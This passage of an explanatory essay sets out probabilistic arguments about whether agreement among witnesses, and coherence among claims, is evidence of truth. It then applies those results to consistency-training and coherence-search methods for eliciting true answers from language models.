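| One | 50% |
| Two, independent | 90% |
| Three, independent | 99% |
| Two, the second copied from the first | 50% |
| Two, both from people guessing at random | 10% |

The two reports agree in all three cases, but the value of that agreement as evidence differs greatly. A copied report adds nothing because the second witness would have named Steve whether or not he was guilty. A guesser names Steve 10 percent of the time, guilty or innocent, so the guess doesn't change the odds of his guilt.

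Olsson notes that if one witness slightly influences another, this weakens the effect of their agreement but doesn't remove it. In this example, if the second witness copies the first 10 percent of the time and otherwise reports independently, two matching reports make Steve's guilt 79 percent likely. If the second witness copies half the time, his guilt is 59 percent likely.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

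Lewis held that each report must have at least a little credibility before agreement among reports can add to it. BonJour claimed that Lewis's example of witnesses shows otherwise, and that agreement can add credibility as long as the reports are independent, even if none has any by itself. Michael Huemer argued against BonJour's claim in 1997, and Olsson later gave a more general proof against it.

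In the proof, independence means conditional independence. Once we know whether a claim is true, learning what one witness said about it doesn't change the probability of what the other will say. Suppose also that neither report alone changes the probability of the claim. Each report must then be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Because the reports are independent, their effects multiply, so the two together also leave the odds unchanged. The guessers in the table are an example.

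Defenders of BonJour question how the proof states his view. William Roche reads him as requiring only that a single report leave the claim no more than 50 percent probable, which is true of the first witness in the table. Two such reports can then make the claim very probable, but only because each one alone raises its probability from 10 to 50 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Lewis's own definition of independence covered only the case where the claim is false. BonJour's claim can be true under that weaker definition, for example if two witnesses are rarely right but always right together.

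Olsson argues that Lewis was also too optimistic, because he sometimes wrote as if enough coherence could make a story highly probable as long as the reports had some initial credibility, however little. If each witness named the culprit 15 percent of the time instead of 50, two matching reports would make Steve's guilt only 22 percent likely, and it would take ten to exceed 90 percent. Someone who doesn't know how reliable the witnesses are therefore can't work out how strongly their agreement supports Steve's guilt.

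Witnesses can lose their independence without talking to each other. Suppose the ten suspects are five pairs of lookalikes, and a mistaken witness always names the culprit's double. One report naming Steve still makes his guilt 50 percent likely, but so do a hundred matching reports, because they would be just as likely if his double were guilty. If witnesses name the double 60 percent of the time and the culprit 40 percent, either of two reports naming Steve would on its own raise the probability of his guilt from 10 to 40 percent. Together they raise it only to 31 percent, because their agreement is evidence that both witnesses made the same mistake.

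### Adding a claim to a story

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence isn't truth-conducive even for good evidence. Their original example was a detective story about a suspect with an identical twin, but a simpler one makes the same point. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. His claim explains the other two, so the larger set is more coherent. But it is less probable that all three claims are true than that the first two are, because Tweety could be an ostrich. The argument has this form:

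1. Adding a claim that the others don't already guarantee makes it less probable that the whole set is true.
2. Adding such a claim sometimes makes the set more coherent.
3. A more coherent set can therefore be less probable.

The usual reply is that the first premise is true of claims in the abstract but not of claims that someone has reported or believes. The relevant probability is that of the claims being true given all the reports, and a new report is also new evidence. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Olsson (2018) describes a counterexample that he and Luc Bovens published in 2002. One witness says that a robbery suspect drove away from the scene at high speed, and another says that the suspect owns the right type of gun. A third witness then says that the suspect deposited a large sum of money the next day.

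A made-up example illustrates how the third report can help. Suppose the suspect has a 20 percent chance of being guilty, and each of the three claims has a 90 percent chance of being true if he is guilty and a 10 percent chance if he isn't. Witnesses report a claim 80 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. The claims and reports are otherwise independent.

| | Car and gun | Car, gun and deposit |
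|---|---|---|
| Probability that all the claims are true, before any reports | 17% | 15% |
| Probability that all the claims are true, given a report of each | 67% | 79% |

The third report makes the suspect's guilt more likely, which in turn makes the first two claims more likely. This increase outweighs the drop in probability from adding another claim that has to be true. The reply shows that Klein and Warfield's argument doesn't refute the view that coherence is truth-conducive, though it doesn't prove that view either.

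### Measuring coherence

To settle whether more coherence means a higher probability of truth, philosophers need a way to measure coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed one in 1999:

coherence = P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ÷ [P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)]

The result is 1 if the claims are independent, and higher if they are more likely to be true together than independent claims would be. David Glass and Olsson separately proposed measuring the overlap between the claims instead, which is the probability that all are true divided by the probability that at least one is. The table applies these measures to pairs of statements about the ten suspects.

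| What the two witnesses say | Joint probability | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "Steve" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both say "Steve, Martin or David" | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The joint probability is a poor measure of coherence because it is the same in the first and third rows, although the witnesses fully agree in the first and not in the third. The other two measures rank the first two rows differently. Olsson suggests that overlap reflects how much the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's measure reflects how striking their agreement is. Philosophers have since proposed many other measures without settling on one.

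Work on language models also uses both kinds of quantity. Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the logarithm of a joint probability, so a set of answers can score well simply because the model finds each one probable. To compare honest and deceptive solutions, they used the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio.

All these measures depend only on what the witnesses say. Two reports naming Steve have a Shogenji value of 10 whether the witnesses saw him, guessed or copied. Any theorem connecting coherence to truth must therefore assume that the reports are independent and individually credible, and that reliability is the same across the sets being compared.

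### Two impossibility results

Even these assumptions aren't enough. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four plausible premises contradict one another:

1. **Separability.** The more coherent a set of reported claims is, the more confident we should be that they are all true, other things equal.
2. **Holism.** Coherence is a property of sets of claims of any size, and not only of how one new claim fits with earlier beliefs.
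3. **Ordering.** Of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons are transitive.
4. **Probabilism.** The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations.

If n independent witnesses are equally reliable and each reports one claim, then

P(all the claims are true, given the reports) = a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the probability, before the reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. The number x is the probability that a witness reports a false claim divided by the probability that the witness reports a true one. It is 0 for perfect witnesses and 1 for useless ones. Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims:

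| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No claims false | 5% | 5% |
| One claim false | 30% | 20% |
| Two claims false | 10% | 70% |
| All three claims false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given reports from reliable witnesses (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| All true, given reports from less reliable witnesses (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

Reliable witnesses rarely make more than one mistake, so the main alternative to all three claims being true is that exactly one is false, which is less likely in Set 2. With less reliable witnesses, two mistakes are also a serious possibility, and it is very likely in Set 2 that two claims are false.

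Ordering and Probabilism imply that one set is at least as coherent as the other, however reliable the witnesses are. If that is Set 1, Separability fails for the reliable witnesses, and if it is Set 2, Separability fails for the less reliable ones. Both sets started at 5 percent, so a difference in starting probability can't explain the conflict. With only two claims, though, holding the starting probability fixed does remove it.

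Bovens and Hartmann regard Ordering as the weakest premise. They suggest that there may be no answer to which of two sets is more coherent, even for someone who knows all the probabilities. Coherence could then still be evidence of truth when one set is clearly more coherent than another.

In 2005, Olsson published a different theorem, which covers only two witnesses who make the same claim. Its main premises are that the reports are independent and individually credible, and that the comparison fixes the probability that a witness is reliable but not how probable the claim was before the reports. A coherence measure is informative if it doesn't give the same value to every case of two witnesses agreeing on a claim. The theorem states that, under these premises, no informative measure is truth-conducive.

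In the example of the ten suspects, suppose each witness is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and makes a claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability. An unreliable witness then has a 10 percent chance of saying "Steve" and a 30 percent chance of saying "Steve, Martin or David".

| | Both say "Steve" | Both say "Steve, Martin or David" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, if each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable | 93% | 89% |
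| Claim is true, if each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable | 33% | 45% |
| A given witness is reliable, starting from 50% | 85% | 68% |
| A given witness is reliable, starting from 10% | 17% | 12% |

Shogenji's measure rates the "Steve" pair as more coherent. That pair is more likely to be true in the first row but less likely in the second, so Shogenji's measure fails in the second row, and a measure that ranked the pairs the opposite way would fail in the first. The overlap measure avoids this conflict only because it gives both pairs the same value. It fails in another case, where it rates two witnesses who agree perfectly above 99 who say "Steve" and one who says "Steve or Martin", although the hundred reports are much better evidence against Steve.

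### What the replies preserve

The results seem paradoxical, since people rely on coherence in science, in court and in everyday life. Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven set out several possible replies in 2007. One, which they have also pursued, is to question what the theorems hold fixed. If "other things equal" covered more than reliability and the starting probability, some of the counterexamples would no longer count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the least problematic way to challenge the premises, but warns that it could make the connection between coherence and truth trivial. If everything on the right-hand side of Bovens and Hartmann's formula had to be equal, the two sets being compared would always have the same probability of being true, leaving no difference for coherence to explain.

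Other philosophers accept the theorems but argue that coherence remains a useful rule of thumb. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, greater coherence goes with a higher probability of truth in most cases. This is compatible with the theorems, which show only that it doesn't always do so. How often it does depends on which cases come up, and simulated probabilities may not resemble those of real beliefs.

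Coherence may also be better evidence about the witnesses than about their claims. In the last two rows of the table, agreement on "Steve" raises the probability that a witness is reliable by more than agreement on the vaguer claim does, from either starting point. Olsson and Stefan Schubert proved in 2007 that, for some coherence measures, higher coherence makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable in a standard type of case. Schubert proved in 2012 that no measure guarantees this in general. The correlations that Paleka and colleagues found address a similar question, because they show how well consistency identifies accurate forecasters, not which of their forecasts are right.

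### A language model as a witness

The witness example gives two tests for whether agreement among a model's answers is evidence that they are true. Each answer should make the claim more probable, and the answers should be conditionally independent given whether the claim is true.

Capable models usually pass the first test on average. A model that picks the correct option on 40 percent of four-option questions, for example, does better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. But such a model can still favour a misconception on some questions, and there agreement makes its answers less accurate, as in the lookalike example.

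The second test, independence, is harder to pass. Asking one model the same question 64 times is more like questioning one witness repeatedly than questioning 64 witnesses, and a validator that shares the generator's misconception will tend to accept the same wrong answer. Answers about different facts are more likely to be independent. Macaw, for example, wrongly believed that a pine is a vertebrate, but its other beliefs about pines conflicted with this.

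High consistency is also little evidence of accuracy in a model trained to be consistent, because the training would have produced agreement whether the answers were true or false. Lewis made a similar point about witnesses, observing that if agreement were evidence however it came about, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth by getting together and adjusting their stories. The same problem affects Internal Coherence Maximization, in which the model chooses each label after seeing the others.

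The methods can still be useful. A detective who hears conflicting reports can reasonably accept the story that fits most of them, if the witnesses reported independently. Consistency training can work the same way, using existing agreement among the model's beliefs to correct the ones that don't fit. Any evidence of truth comes from that existing agreement, and the training only makes use of it.

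### Whether pretraining rules out coherent falsehoods

A conspiracy theory can be highly coherent, so a method that searches for coherent answers might find one. Qiu and colleagues discuss this version of the alternative-systems objection. They reply that the search measures coherence with a pretrained model's probabilities, and most coherent falsehoods score low from the start because they contradict the text the model learned from. They add that models with stronger reasoning should find contradictions that aren't obvious from the text alone. In their view, coherence amplifies a tendency towards truth that the model already has from pretraining. This is Lewis's position rather than BonJour's, because it requires the model's answers to have some credibility before they support one another.

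Pretraining partly answers the isolation objection, which is that beliefs can be coherent without any connection to the world. Much of the pretraining text comes from people who observed or measured something, so a model's beliefs are indirectly connected to the world. But training for consistency adds no new observations, so if the text is wrong or out of date, this training can't supply the continuing input from the world that BonJour required.

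Qiu and colleagues connect their method with reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. A person seeking it compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises either until they agree. Someone who believes that all promises are binding but that a promise to commit murder isn't would have to change one of those beliefs. Gibbs sampling similarly revises each answer in light of the others. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong reasoning model could one day do this across all its pretraining data and find the system of beliefs that explains the world most coherently.

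As precedents, Qiu and colleagues cite special relativity, which arose from a conflict between the fixed speed of light and accepted ideas about fast-moving objects, and the rejection of slavery, which conflicted with the principle of universal human rights. These examples show that looking for contradictions can expose deep errors, but they also suggest that a system may need new observations or ideas before a contradiction appears. Qiu and colleagues describe defences of slavery as incoherent with "new, incoming observations", in which they include the idea of universal rights. A person who had never accepted that idea could have reached an equilibrium that included slavery. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining contains enough information to pick out a single best equilibrium.

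The paper states that the method works only if the true answers are more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. The condition is fairly easy to meet because the model can still get individual questions wrong.

Meeting this condition doesn't ensure that the search will select the true labels. In the example with 1,000 claims, a set of labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would take about 287 bits to describe on average. The true labels take only about 75 bits, so they easily meet the condition, but the labels that follow common opinion take slightly fewer, and the search selects the set with the shortest description. The set most likely to displace the true labels is one that is also true almost everywhere.

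Widespread misconceptions are competitors of this kind. They fit the pretraining text because it contains them, often many times. People also tend to get them from one another rather than from observation, so a thousand web pages that repeat a misconception may be no stronger evidence than the first. Counting copies as independent reports quickly leads to overconfidence. If five reports name Steve and four of them are copies, he is still only 50 percent likely to be guilty, but someone who took all five to be independent would put the probability above 99.9 percent.

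A pretrained model can also assign high probability to a claim because it appears often in the training text, even if every copy comes from one source. The model may learn to discount such claims, since the text also includes corrections, encyclopedias and arguments about which sources to trust. But it has to learn this during pretraining, because a search for coherent answers takes the model's probabilities as given and cannot separately distinguish well-supported beliefs from frequently copied ones.
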